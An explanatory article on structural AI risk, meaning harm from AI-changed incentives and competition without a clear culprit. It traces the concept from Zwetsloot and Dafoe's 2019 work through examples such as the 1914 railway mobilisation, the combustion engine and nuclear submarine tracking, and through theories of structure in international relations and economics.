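# Structural AI Risk: Harm from Changed Incentives with No One Clearly at Fault

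## What is structural AI risk?

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that arises because artificial intelligence (AI) and the conditions in which people make decisions shape each other. The harm can occur even when nobody uses AI for a bad purpose and every system works as its makers intended. Fossil fuels are the usual comparison. People burned coal, oil and gas for transport, heat and light, in machines that worked as designed, and nobody set out to warm the planet. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the latest annual count by an international team of scientists, projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels for the year, and a concentration in the air 54% above the pre-industrial level. A commuter who gives up driving bears all of the inconvenience but reduces that total by perhaps a few tonnes.

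Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, use climate change to show that a technology can cause harm without misuse or malfunction. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, makes the same point about the combustion engine and adds urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare and strategic bombers to the harms that followed from it. Dafoe argues that we can't easily fault one person or group for negligence or malice in any of these cases. But strategic bombers do their damage on purpose, so at most the people who developed the engine are blameless for it. Climate change also became harder to call an innocent side effect once scientists had explained it and people kept burning fuel. The comparison still supports the narrower claim that a great deal of harm can build up without a broken machine or a single culprit whose better behaviour would have prevented it.

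### Misuse and accidents before 2019

In the late 2010s, writers on AI policy mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse risk and accident risk. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) summarized this usage. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases involve an intent to harm, such as making a fake video to disrupt an election or turning a drone into a bomb that finds its own target. Accident risk is the possibility that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.

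Earlier authors had defined both accidents and misuse more narrowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda for machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems improve through experience), traced accidents to mistakes in building a system, such as specifying the wrong objective or taking too little care over how the system learns. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues counted as misuse any practice that aims to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

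Neither definition covers harm that careful engineers and well-meaning users cause together. People in the field had noticed this gap by May 2016, when Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, would make AI a priority. After discussing misuse and accident risks, it briefly described "other risks", which stem from the widespread use of AI rather than from any particular accident or misuse. For example, automation could worsen inequality and leave many people with worse jobs. Karnofsky expected to spend less effort on such risks because they would probably develop gradually and leave time to respond, were less likely to end in a global catastrophe, and were already getting somewhat more attention from other people.

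Brundage and colleagues excluded indirect threats, such as mass unemployment, from their report. They also excluded "system-level threats", which come from the interaction of actors who have no malicious aims. Their examples included a race between competing groups that leads each to neglect safety, and a conflict that spirals out of control because autonomous weapons act faster and faster. They called these threats real, important and urgent, but beyond the scope of their document. Allan Dafoe co-wrote the report. When he and Remco Zwetsloot took up the subject a year later, they thanked four of his co-authors for their help, so the concept came from the same small group that had just finished a long study of misuse.

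### The article of February 2019

Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale University and a research fellow at Georgetown University. Dafoe was an associate professor at the University of Oxford, where he directed the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group that studied how societies should make decisions about AI. Zwetsloot was also an affiliate of the group. Both worked on international security, which shaped much of the article. Its leading examples concern nuclear weapons, cyber conflict and military autonomy, and it generally describes rivals who cannot fully trust each other.

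An outline of the idea appears in the slides of a talk, Dafoe's *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019). The schedule in Gronlund's *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019) places the talk on 5 January, at a conference in Puerto Rico on the long-term future of AI. One slide, headed "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence" and credited to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, set eight "structural sources of risk" beside accidents and misuse:

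- diffuse harms and benefits
- high uncertainty
- a fast-moving problem
- irreversible achievements
- unclear responsibility
- wide availability for both good and bad uses
- highly technical subject matter
- competitive incentives

The same eight items appear near the start of the slides as reasons why AI will be hard to govern, and most of them fit that purpose better. High uncertainty, for example, makes regulation difficult but does not by itself explain how people are harmed. Competitive incentives partly explain the harm, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe built on competition when they wrote up the idea.

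Their article came out on 11 February 2019 in *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security. They worried that the nearly 20 national AI plans governments had adopted by then would address too narrow a range of problems. Analysts who think only of misuse and accidents, they argued, tend to look at the last step before a harm, where a person misbehaves or a machine fails, and miss what made that step likely. They proposed adding a "structural perspective", which examines how AI shapes the often competitive environments in which people develop and use it, and how those environments shape AI in turn. "Structure" here means, roughly, a situation's environment and the incentives it creates.

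The article organises this perspective around two questions.

AI could change the environment in which people make decisions, putting pressure on even competent and well-intentioned decision-makers to make harmful or risky choices. For example, it could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping a state find and destroy the weapons its rival keeps for retaliation, and it could favour attackers over defenders in cyber operations. Examples outside security include monopolistic markets, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy.

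Competition can lead people to accept more risk from AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers who feared it would compare badly with competitors' cars had switched off its emergency braking. Similarly, armed forces might adopt autonomous weapons despite the risk of accidents because an adversary has already done so.

AI plays a different part in the two sets of examples. In the nuclear case, the harm need not involve an AI system. Suppose better data analysis lets one country track another's missile submarines. The second country fears it could lose its ability to strike back, so in a crisis it escalates early, with ordinary weapons under human command. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold that AI would still have raised the risk of that war. In the Uber case, an AI system was driving the car, and the death looked at first like a plain accident. The structural question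 is why the engineers had accepted the danger.

The effects these questions address can also reinforce each other. If AI made cyberattacks more tempting, a government might rush to deploy its own automated defences with less testing, and its rivals would then have to plan for those defences. The article notes that AI might also change the environment in ways that make people safer or more willing to cooperate, but it covers only the risks.

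### Incentives, externalities and equilibrium

Much of the later discussion relies on four terms from economics, and a crowd at a stadium can illustrate all of them. *Cash on the table* (Frank, 2016) describes spectators who all stand to get a better view but see no better than if everyone had stayed seated.

An *incentive* is anything that makes one choice more attractive to a person than another. For example, a spectator at a game sees more by standing while everyone else is sitting, and so has an incentive to stand.

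An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. A spectator who stands to get a better view worsens the view for the people in the row behind. Anderson and Auffhammer, in *Pounds That Kill*, describe air pollution and traffic congestion as the classic cases, which are externalities because the cost of the private choice does not reflect the harm to the public.

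The people in the row behind now have a reason to stand too, and so do those behind them, until the whole crowd is standing. This is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing their own choice alone. A spectator who sits down now will see only other people's backs. Calling it an equilibrium doesn't imply that it is good.

An outcome is *Pareto-inferior* when another possible outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. The standing crowd is in such an outcome, because if everyone sat down, they would all see just as well and could rest their legs. No spectator can bring this about alone, and even if the crowd agreed to sit, each person would again have a reason to stand. Stewards could solve the problem by enforcing a rule, but politely asking one spectator to sit would not be enough.

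Frank uses the stadium example to argue that many critics of markets blame market failings on conspiracies by powerful companies, when the cause is often competition between individuals for relative advantage. Analysts of structural AI risk similarly look for the source of a danger in competition between developers or states before they look for a wrongdoer.

The stadium analogy fits some of the 2019 examples better than others. Like the standing spectators, two countries that both rush untested weapons into service may each end up less safe than if both had waited, and neither can safely wait alone. The Uber case involves both an incentive and an externality, since engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit, and people on the street bore part of the danger. But one company's decision does not show that the whole industry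 was in an equilibrium that no firm could escape. Job losses fit worst, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted them as structural. When a company replaces its workers with software, its owners and customers may gain while the workers lose. Undoing the change would then make somebody worse off, so the outcome is not Pareto-inferior, however bad it may be for those who lost their jobs.

### From perspective to category

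The article asked analysts to "complement" the misuse and accident perspectives with a structural one. On this reading, the three overlap. The Uber crash was an accident, but it also had structural causes, which an investigator finds by asking about the engineers' incentives as well as the car's software. Clarke and Whittlestone explicitly defend this reading. They describe structural risk as primarily a way of looking at risks rather than a fixed list of them. Because an analyst can look at any risk this way, they think it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They prefer to ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular danger. They allow that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided the author says so and accepts that its borders will be vague.

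Many later writers have used the term as the name of a category, a use that goes back to the original work. The January 2019 slide has "structural risks" in the plural, next to accidents and misuse, as does the last paragraph of the *Lawfare* article.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. Its authors include Dafoe, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance. The paper names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented. The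 paper adds that the areas overlap and are not a categorisation, but in practice the division still determines who works on what. The plan leaves out structural risks because each may need its own approach, and because the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily supply.

Official usage now includes a similar category called "systemic risks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. It also notes that a risk may belong to more than one group.

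Whether people treat structural risk as a perspective or a category affects what they can sensibly say about the evidence. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools available to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), lists structural risks as a category beside misuse, mistakes and misalignment. It describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical and not yet realised. That is reasonable if the scope is large-scale effects that might follow if agents took over work from great numbers of human operators, but it would be an odd judgement about structural causes in the 2019 sense. A researcher looking for those causes would examine mistakes that agents have already made and ask whether competition had led a company to release the agent too early, or to give it tools that it could not yet use safely.

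## Why look past the person or system at fault?

The case for a structural perspective is mainly about prevention. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that people who trace a harm to a culprit or a faulty machine tend to choose remedies to match, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for offenders. There may have been earlier and better chances to prevent the harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

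1. Analyses of misuse and accidents tend to stop at the last step before a harm.
2. That step often had earlier causes, including the incentives and options of the people involved.
3. In many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same.
4. In those situations, the best remedy, and sometimes the only one, is to shift many people's behaviour in a coordinated way.
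5. Technologies, including AI, can change people's incentives and options even when they work as intended and nobody deliberately misuses them.
6. Analysts should therefore study how AI and the decision environment shape each other, as well as studying misuse and accidents.

The third premise is the boldest, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe present it as a starting assumption of the structural perspective. Their conclusion doesn't strictly depend on it, because incentives that helped cause a harm are worth studying even when one person could have prevented the harm. The premise supports the stronger view that correcting people one at a time will often fail.

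### Three separate claims

The argument is that analysts stop at the last step in the causal chain, and that changing one agent would not reduce the risk. The second claim leads to the single-agent test, which is whether changing one agent's behaviour would noticeably change the level of risk. The expected change depends on how many agents there are and how their risks combine.

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI could harm society even if "no one obviously misuses the technology", and added that some of the same outcomes could also be malicious. Their argument does not involve blame. They mention disasters that nobody necessarily wanted, but a person can be at fault without wanting any harm, like a builder who skips an inspection before a roof falls in. Dafoe claimed that no individual or group can fairly be blamed the following year, in his remark about the combustion engine. In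 the next sentence of that essay, he adds that it is harder to find a single agent whose behaviour we could change, or a chance to intervene close to the harm. Each of these three claims can be true when the other two are false, though readers can easily take them for one.

Suppose the owner of a haulage company sets delivery times that drivers can meet only by going without sleep, and a driver dozes off and crashes. If the police look only at the driver, they consider only the last cause of the crash. They miss the owner, who is clearly to blame and could have removed most of the danger by changing the schedule.

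Suppose ten people with separate grudges each put a fatal dose of poison in the same man's soup. He would still have died if any one of them had relented, so changing one agent makes no difference. But all ten are guilty, and a detective who studies only the poisoning misses nothing important.

Finally, a careful driver with no history of illness has a seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist. Nobody is at fault, but the cyclist would have been unhurt if the driver had taken the train that morning, and there is no underlying pressure for an investigator to find.

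Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others. The Uber crash shows how people can stop looking for causes too soon, since commentators first blamed the car's vision system. It gives much weaker support to the other two claims. The car detected the pedestrian early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had disabled the brake. They could probably have saved her life by leaving it on, and it is hard to call them blameless for disabling it on a public road. A defender of the structural view could reply that other engineers under the same pressure would have done the same. That may be right, but it changes the question from whether these engineers could have prevented the crash to whether different engineers in their jobs would have.

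### The avalanche

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche. A skier may set off the slide, but when the snow is deep and unstable, another skier or a gust of wind could have done the same. They suggest it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

The avalanche comparison works best when triggers are common and almost any of them could start the slide. Keeping one skier off a dangerous slope achieves little if fifty more are on their way up. If triggers are rare, the snow may settle or melt before anyone disturbs it. Applying the comparison to a political crisis therefore requires some idea of how many triggers there were, as well as how dangerous the underlying conditions were. Unlike snow, people can also see the danger and step back, and they have often created the dangerous conditions themselves.

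### The railways of 1914

The main historical example in the 2019 article is the outbreak of the First World War. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary set out to punish Serbia, with Germany's support. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. By early August all five countries were at war.

One explanation assigns the railways a large role. In *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the UK's National Archives, Bruno Derrick recounts how Prussia used trains in 1870 to assemble 462,000 soldiers on the French frontier, where they faced only 270,000. Over the next four decades, Europe's track tripled to 180,000 miles, and the number of daily trains a double line could carry rose from 12 to 60. Governments came to rely on this network to move armies of millions.

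Mobilisation meant calling up reservists and carrying them to the frontier with their horses, guns and food. Staff officers fixed each train's route and departure time in advance, and a train that left late or went somewhere else would tie up track and carriages that the next one needed. On this account, a government could not call up part of its army, or pause halfway, without disrupting the rest of the plan while its enemy carried on. Ministers who might have preferred a limited, reversible warning therefore had to choose between full mobilisation and none.

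Germany's war plan made speed even more important. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum of historians and political scientists, Marc Trachtenberg explains that the Schlieffen Plan relied on Germany mobilising faster than Russia. Germany would send most of its troops west, leaving its eastern border thinly defended, and try to defeat France before Russia was ready. If Russia prepared while Germany waited, the plan would fail. Even a precautionary call-up in Russia therefore gave the German generals a reason to act quickly.

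The historian A. J. P. Taylor made this explanation famous. Derrick quotes him as saying that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". In his 1969 book *War by Time-Table*, Taylor also drew a lesson for his own time: "The deterrent failed to deter". Barbara Tuchman had written in 1962 that heads of state tried to back away from the brink, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

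Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered. Some of the evidence fits the railway explanation well. Russia began secret preparations after meetings on 24 and 25 July, and by 28 July the chief of the German general staff was warning that Germany's position grew worse every day. In the early hours of 30 July the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution. Russia ordered general mobilisation that same day, before diplomacy had time to work. Trachtenberg considers it "largely correct" that this order cut short a process that would normally have led to an agreement. But he points out that the governments had shown little interest in compromise until military preparations made war look likely, so the preparations also helped to start the negotiations.

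Other scholars think that Germany wanted the war. In the same forum, Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, because Russia would soon be too strong to fight. Stephen Schuker largely agrees. An MIT course handout supports this view by pointing out that the Germans learned of Russia's preparations on 27 July, yet Bethmann did not change course until late on 29 July. Trachtenberg attributes this delay to Bethmann's belief that the Russians were bluffing. In *War Planning 1914*, Hamilton also focuses on the decisions of small groups of leaders, and holds that their judgments about threats caused the war.

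The railways could have influenced those judgments without forcing anyone to act. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, finds that new technology played only a small part in the arms race on land, which was mostly a contest over trained men and readiness. However, France and Russia agreed in 1913 on a railway programme that would let Russia move its divisions up to 30% faster by 1917–18. This gave German leaders one reason to believe that their position would worsen with time. They may also have misunderstood how railways affected warfare. Van Evera (1984) lists railways among the inventions that had strengthened defenders, at a time when Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would have the advantage. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, argues that railways may not have led directly to war but did increase the pace of international competition.

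The evidence that railways changed incentives is stronger than the evidence that they set off a process nobody could stop. This fits the structural argument, which is about incentives, and it holds even if Copeland is right that Germany chose to fight. An explanation that covered only Germany's decision would leave out part of why Germany made it when it did.

The single-agent test gives a less convenient result. Trachtenberg thinks events could easily have gone differently, for instance if Britain had moved sooner diplomatically. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), a round table of historians, opens by noting that scholars have recently called the war "improbable" and stressed the stability of the international system, since earlier Balkan crises had passed without a general war. Stevenson gives a reason to doubt that stability, which is that from 1905 onwards the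 crises came faster and each was more acute than the one before. Structural pressure toward war was probably growing, but nobody can be confident that a different trigger would soon have set off the same war.

Trachtenberg remarks that the timetable story always had a certain appeal because it excused political leaders from blame. Derrick describes sleepy villages on the German side of the border with extremely long station platforms, built so that troops could get off trains. That makes it a stretch to call the railways a peaceful technology with an unlucky side effect. The story can still be useful as a warning, even if the history is doubtful. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's interpretation mistaken, but credits it with considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

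### The combustion engine

Dafoe's example of the combustion engine includes harms that built up over decades through the choices of millions of people. One of these, urban sprawl, fits all three claims fairly well. A family buys a car and moves to a bigger house outside town. Shops follow their customers, bus services lose passengers, and the next family finds it harder to live without a car. The suburb would look much the same if one family had stayed where it was, and it would be odd to accuse any of the families of negligence. Town planners had more influence than any one family, but they too were responding to what people with cars wanted.

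Only the last-step claim clearly holds for the military items on Dafoe's list. A historian who looked only at the generals' orders would miss why engines had made fast offensives such as blitzkrieg attractive. But these harms were deliberate, and one government's decision not to invade would have made an enormous difference.

If we apply the single-agent test to the engine's inventors instead, we find that the technology was likely to appear. If one inventor had given up, another would very probably have succeeded. That doesn't mean every later use of the engine was equally likely. Dafoe's wording is also more cautious than the claim that no one is at fault, since it may be hard to fault any *one* person or group when many share the blame.

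### When one person matters

One objection is that individuals sometimes do change the course of events, and Dafoe himself gives an example. In 1945 and 1946, officials tried to place nuclear weapons under international control. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, almost caused it to fail, and Bernard Baruch, who presented a version of it to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly.

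General Dobrorolsky, who headed the Russian army's mobilisation section in 1914, held both views. He wrote in 1923 that the war was already settled after the government's decisions of 24 July. In the same article, Trachtenberg notes, he said that war could have been avoided at the time if other men had been in charge of the Russian military.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim only that changing one agent makes little difference in many situations, so a few exceptions do not refute them. They can also distinguish the risk of war from the war that happened. A more patient minister might have prevented the war of August 1914, but the alliances, the Schlieffen Plan and the Russian railway programme would still have been in place at the next crisis.

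That reply has merit, but delay is more valuable than it implies, because the danger may pass in the meantime. Stevenson describes an earlier land arms race, from 1887 to 1893, that began much like the one before 1914 but ended in a fairly stable balance.

The nuclear case suggests a better reply, that one person can do a great deal by changing the conditions for everybody else. Bush, Oppenheimer, Groves and Baruch mattered so much because they were working on an arrangement that would have bound every country. An analyst who looks for structural causes is more likely to notice who could make such a change.

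### How far back to look

Another objection is that every cause has a cause of its own. Russia's alliance with France contributed to its mobilisation, France's defeat by Prussia contributed to the alliance, and a historian could trace the chain back for centuries. If there is always an earlier cause, any analysis stops too soon, and the advice to look further back doesn't help in deciding where to stop.

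It is best to trace the harm back to a cause that people can still change, and whose change would reduce the risk more than further work on the last step. Dafoe compares this to cancer, where policies to reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy. Smoking comes much earlier in the chain, but governments can still reduce it by taxing cigarettes. Going back further, to the discovery of tobacco, would not help because no one can undo it. The single-agent test identifies cases in which the last step is a poor place to work. If punishing one offender or retraining one engineer would leave the danger unchanged, it makes sense to look further back.

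Looking past the person or system at fault makes conclusions less certain. Doctors can compare millions of smokers with millions of non-smokers, but historians have only one July 1914 to study. Robert Jervis, who introduces the 2017 forum, expects that scholars will never reach a lasting agreement about the war's origins, and finds it discouraging that they cannot tell leaders what they should have done to avoid it. Anyone who argues that AI is making a war more likely faces the same difficulty, without hindsight.

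Looking further back can also identify people who deserve some of the blame. Jervis teaches students about situations in which each side does best for itself by refusing to cooperate, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Occasionally a student asks, "Who put the people in this situation?" For 1914, part of the answer is the German staff officers who adopted a war plan that left very little time for talks. They adopted it years before the crisis, when they still had time to consider alternatives.

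## What does "structure" mean?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe briefly explain "structure" as the environment and incentives of a situation, and add that social scientists often use the term. But social scientists mean several things by it. Some mean the lack of any government above states, and others mean something closer to laws and customs. Some of these meanings leave almost no way for a new technology to change a structure, so they fit poorly with the concept of structural risk, which assumes that AI can do so.

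The submarine example from 2019 shows how the definitions differ. Two rival states each rely on hidden missile submarines for second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. One of them develops AI that can track the other's submarines. The comparison doesn't depend on whether anyone can do this yet, though that matters a great deal for policy.

### Structure and agency

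Social scientists usually contrast structure with *agency*, people's capacity to choose and act for themselves. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim held that a society is more than the sum of its members. As Ruggie explains in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (1983), Durkheim reserved the term "social facts" for things that exist outside individuals, constrain their behaviour and cannot be changed just by willing it. Money is an example, because a shopkeeper who decides that banknotes are only paper will still need them to pay the rent.

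Zwetsloot and Dafoe class the usual remedies for misuse and accidents as focused on agency, because those remedies aim to change one person's behaviour. A structural analyst suspects that another person in the same position would do much the same.

Incentives alone don't separate structure from agency, because both involve them. The threat of prison gives a would-be attacker a reason to hold back, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat it as a remedy aimed at an individual. The difference seems to be whether an incentive belongs to a person or to a position. A bribe gives one admiral a reason to start a fight, but an honest successor would refuse it. If the enemy can find a country's submarines, however, every president in charge of them has a reason to act early in a crisis.

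### Anarchy and the great powers

The best-known theory of structure in international relations comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Ruggie's article is a review of his book *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz wanted to explain why relations between states follow similar patterns from century to century, even though the states and their weapons change. He concluded that the system as a whole constrains its members, and he defined political structure by three components:

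- **Ordering principle.** A system may have a central authority or lack one. States live in *anarchy*, which here means only that nobody has the right to command them. Each must look after its own security.
- **Differentiation of units.** The members of a system may perform different functions, as courts and parliaments do within a country. Waltz thought that anarchy pushes all states to take on the same tasks, so he dropped this component from his account of international politics.
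- **Distribution of capabilities.** Power may be concentrated in a few states or spread among many. Waltz measured this by counting the great powers, much as economists classify a market by counting its large firms.

Structure rarely changes under this definition. The modern state system has always been anarchic, with no central authority, and Waltz counted three centuries with several great powers before the Second World War left only two.

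For Waltz, new weapons do not change the structure of international politics. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he accepts that big changes in transport, communication and warfare strongly affect how states deal with one another, but places them "at the unit level", among the attributes of particular states. He considers nuclear weapons the greatest such change in modern history, and perhaps in all of history, but states still have to provide for their own security, so the structure remains anarchic.

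If nuclear weapons did not change the structure, software that finds the submarines carrying them is very unlikely to. Waltz would recognise a structural change only if AI altered the number of great powers, for instance by making one state so strong that no other could compete with it. That could happen, but the danger in the submarine example is different, because two great powers remain and each has more reason to fear the other.

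Waltz's own views on nuclear weapons make this verdict hard to accept. MacDonald (2018) recounts in *Saving Grace or Achilles Heel?* that soon after the 1979 book, Waltz came to believe that nuclear deterrence had made war between nuclear powers extremely unlikely. On that view, a unit-level change had done more for peace than the structure that was supposed to explain peace and war. MacDonald argues that nuclear weapons undercut every part of Waltz's definition because they reduce the risk of attack, which is the main danger of anarchy, divide states into those that have the bomb and those that do not, and make comparisons of military strength matter much less.

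Waltz argued in his defence that the stabilising factor was the relationship between states that can each retaliate, which depends on the distribution of nuclear weapons and is therefore structural. MacDonald replies that having the weapons seems to be enough, since no nuclear power has fought a major war with another, whatever the state of their forces. And if the distribution of secure nuclear forces is part of the structure, then AI that takes away one side's ability to retaliate, as in the submarine case, changes the structure, and Waltz can no longer put every change in weaponry at the unit level. Waltz would probably have doubted the scenario itself. He thought that the slightest chance of one or a few warheads getting through would deter an attacker, and no government could be sure of finding every submarine.

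Ruggie objects that Waltz cannot explain how structures change. Medieval Europe was also an anarchy, because neither pope nor emperor had central control, yet it worked very differently from a system of modern states. In an example Ruggie borrows from the historian Joseph Strayer, a king of France might write on the same day to the count of Flanders, who was his vassal, to the count of Luxembourg, who was a prince of the Holy Roman Empire but drew a French pension, and to the king of Sicily, who ruled his own state but was also a French royal prince. Authority overlapped in ways that a modern map could not show. Ruggie argues that Waltz missed the shift to exclusive, sovereign territories because he had dropped the differentiation of units. Waltz took differentiation to mean differences between the members of a system, but Ruggie says it should also cover the principle that separates them.

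To explain such changes, Ruggie draws on Durkheim, who thought that societies change as their "dynamic density" grows, meaning the quantity, speed and variety of dealings among their members. Waltz treats these dealings as activity inside the structure that cannot alter it. Ruggie objects that structural change can ultimately come only from what a system's members do, so Waltz's theory contains "only a reproductive logic, but no transformational logic". He argues that Waltz partly assumed continuity in advance, not that Waltz was wrong to expect it.

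This matters for AI because the two questions in the 2019 article cover both technology's effect on structure and structure's effect on technology. Waltz allows mostly for the influence of structure on states. Ruggie proposes a better way to judge new developments in a world with two superpowers. An analyst should ask whether the balance between the superpowers can still dampen the dangers of anarchy, not only whether they are still ahead of everyone else. By that test, the submarine case would be a serious structural matter even if the number of great powers stayed the same.

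### Payoffs, offence and defence

Like Waltz, Robert Jervis starts from the lack of a world government, but he lets much more vary under that condition. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, he argues that this anarchy can leave every state worse off than it could be, even if all of them are content with the world as it is. He uses Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts the others may therefore chase the rabbit first, although he too would rather have shared the stag.

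The outcome depends on the *payoffs*, or how good or bad each possible result is for each actor. States are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others. They are also more likely to cooperate when mutual cooperation is much better than mutual hostility, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. All of these conditions can change while anarchy stays the same.

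Jervis singles out two influences on the payoffs, both of which depend partly on technology. One is the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether attacking or defending has the advantage. The other is whether weapons and postures for defence look different from those for attack. If attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, even a peaceful state will alarm its neighbours by trying to protect itself. A state can make itself safe without frightening anyone if defenders have the advantage and the difference is plain.

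Nuclear submarines cannot stop an incoming missile, but they can survive an attack and retaliate. Jervis treats secure retaliation as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because a state that expects destruction in return has no reason to attack. AI that finds the submarines would weaken that advantage. It would also make intentions harder to read, since a navy that wanted to limit wartime damage to its own cities would build much the same tracking network as a navy preparing to strike first.

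On Jervis's account, the software gives its owner more to gain from attacking first and the rival more to lose by waiting. This is a structural change if "structure" includes payoffs. But the account takes for granted what states want, and a state determined to conquer its neighbour might behave the same way whatever the offence-defence balance. Offence is also often hard to distinguish from defence in practice.

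### Rules of the game

Ruggie also draws on economists' writing about structure. He explains the end of the medieval order using an economic history by Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas. Growing populations made land less productive per person, markets widened, and rulers reorganised property rights to raise revenue. Millions of ordinary dealings helped to produce a system of sovereign states that no one had planned.

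*Institutions* (North, 1991) defines institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social interaction. They include formal constraints, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. Together with the ordinary constraints that economists study, they determine a person's *choice set*, the options open to them, and so what is feasible and profitable. Institutions therefore provide the incentive structure of an economy. For example, a tenant farmer has little reason to drain a field if his landlord can evict him at any time, but a secure lease would give him a reason without any change to his land or tools.

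A technology might also seem to be an institution, because people devise it and it can constrain them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe repeats a famous allegation that the New York planner Robert Moses built bridges too low for buses in order to keep people without cars, many of them Black, away from the beach. A law against buses on that road would be an institution in North's sense. Whether or not the story is true, a low bridge would have the same effect without police to enforce it.

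In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, North distinguishes institutions, which he calls "the rules of the game", from technology, and says that together they determine the costs of trading and producing. There are good reasons for the separation. A rule works because people expect others to follow or enforce it, and a parliament can repeal it quickly, whereas a bridge has to be physically demolished. Most technologies are also not meant to regulate how people treat each other. However, economists have not settled the boundary, and *The New Institutionalism*, an assessment of North's work and influence, criticizes the "multiplicity of notions" about what an institution is.

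The submarine-tracking system changes the choice set on the day it starts working, because a first strike that was hopeless becomes conceivable. But in North's usage the system is not an institution, and it does not immediately change institutions such as treaties and naval customs. It may affect them later. A government that had agreed to limit its missile forces might refuse to renew the agreement once some of those missiles were exposed.

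North also helps in thinking about remedies, because institutions in his sense are easier to alter than structure in Waltz's sense. Waltz held that only a structural change can cure a strong structural effect. Since international organisations lack the necessary power, he saw the best hope in a small number of great powers acting for the system as a whole. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly recommend institutional remedies: regulation and legal liability within countries, and norms between them. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, as a case where rivals held off the dangerous effects of a new technology, at least for a while. Such arrangements need an agreed definition of the problem, agreed limits, and ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. Monitoring and punishment are difficult to provide under anarchy, so Waltz's point still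 partly applies.

### Competition as selection

In 2015, before he turned to AI risk, Dafoe proposed a broader theory called *military-economic adaptationism*. It holds that military and economic competition confines the development of technology and society to fairly predictable paths. The theory is a version of *technological determinism*, a family of views that hold that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Many scholars use that label only as a criticism.

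The theory explains change by selection. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves, and some of these make their users richer or stronger in war. Other societies then copy these practices, are conquered or lose influence. Eventually the successful practices become widespread, even if few people wanted them. This differs from an explanation based on incentives because nobody has to foresee the result. A ruler who ignores an incentive is evidence against a theory about what rulers choose, but selection can remove that ruler and leave the pattern in place. Waltz similarly argued that states must imitate successful rivals or "fall by the wayside".

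Japan is the leading example in *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. Its rulers had deliberately limited technological development for centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships, and the United States used its greater military power to force Japan to open to trade. Within 15 years Japan had undergone the Meiji Restoration and was trying desperately to catch up. The episode supports Dafoe's view that competition can eventually defeat a policy of restraint. It also shows that the policy lasted for centuries while no stronger rival interfered.

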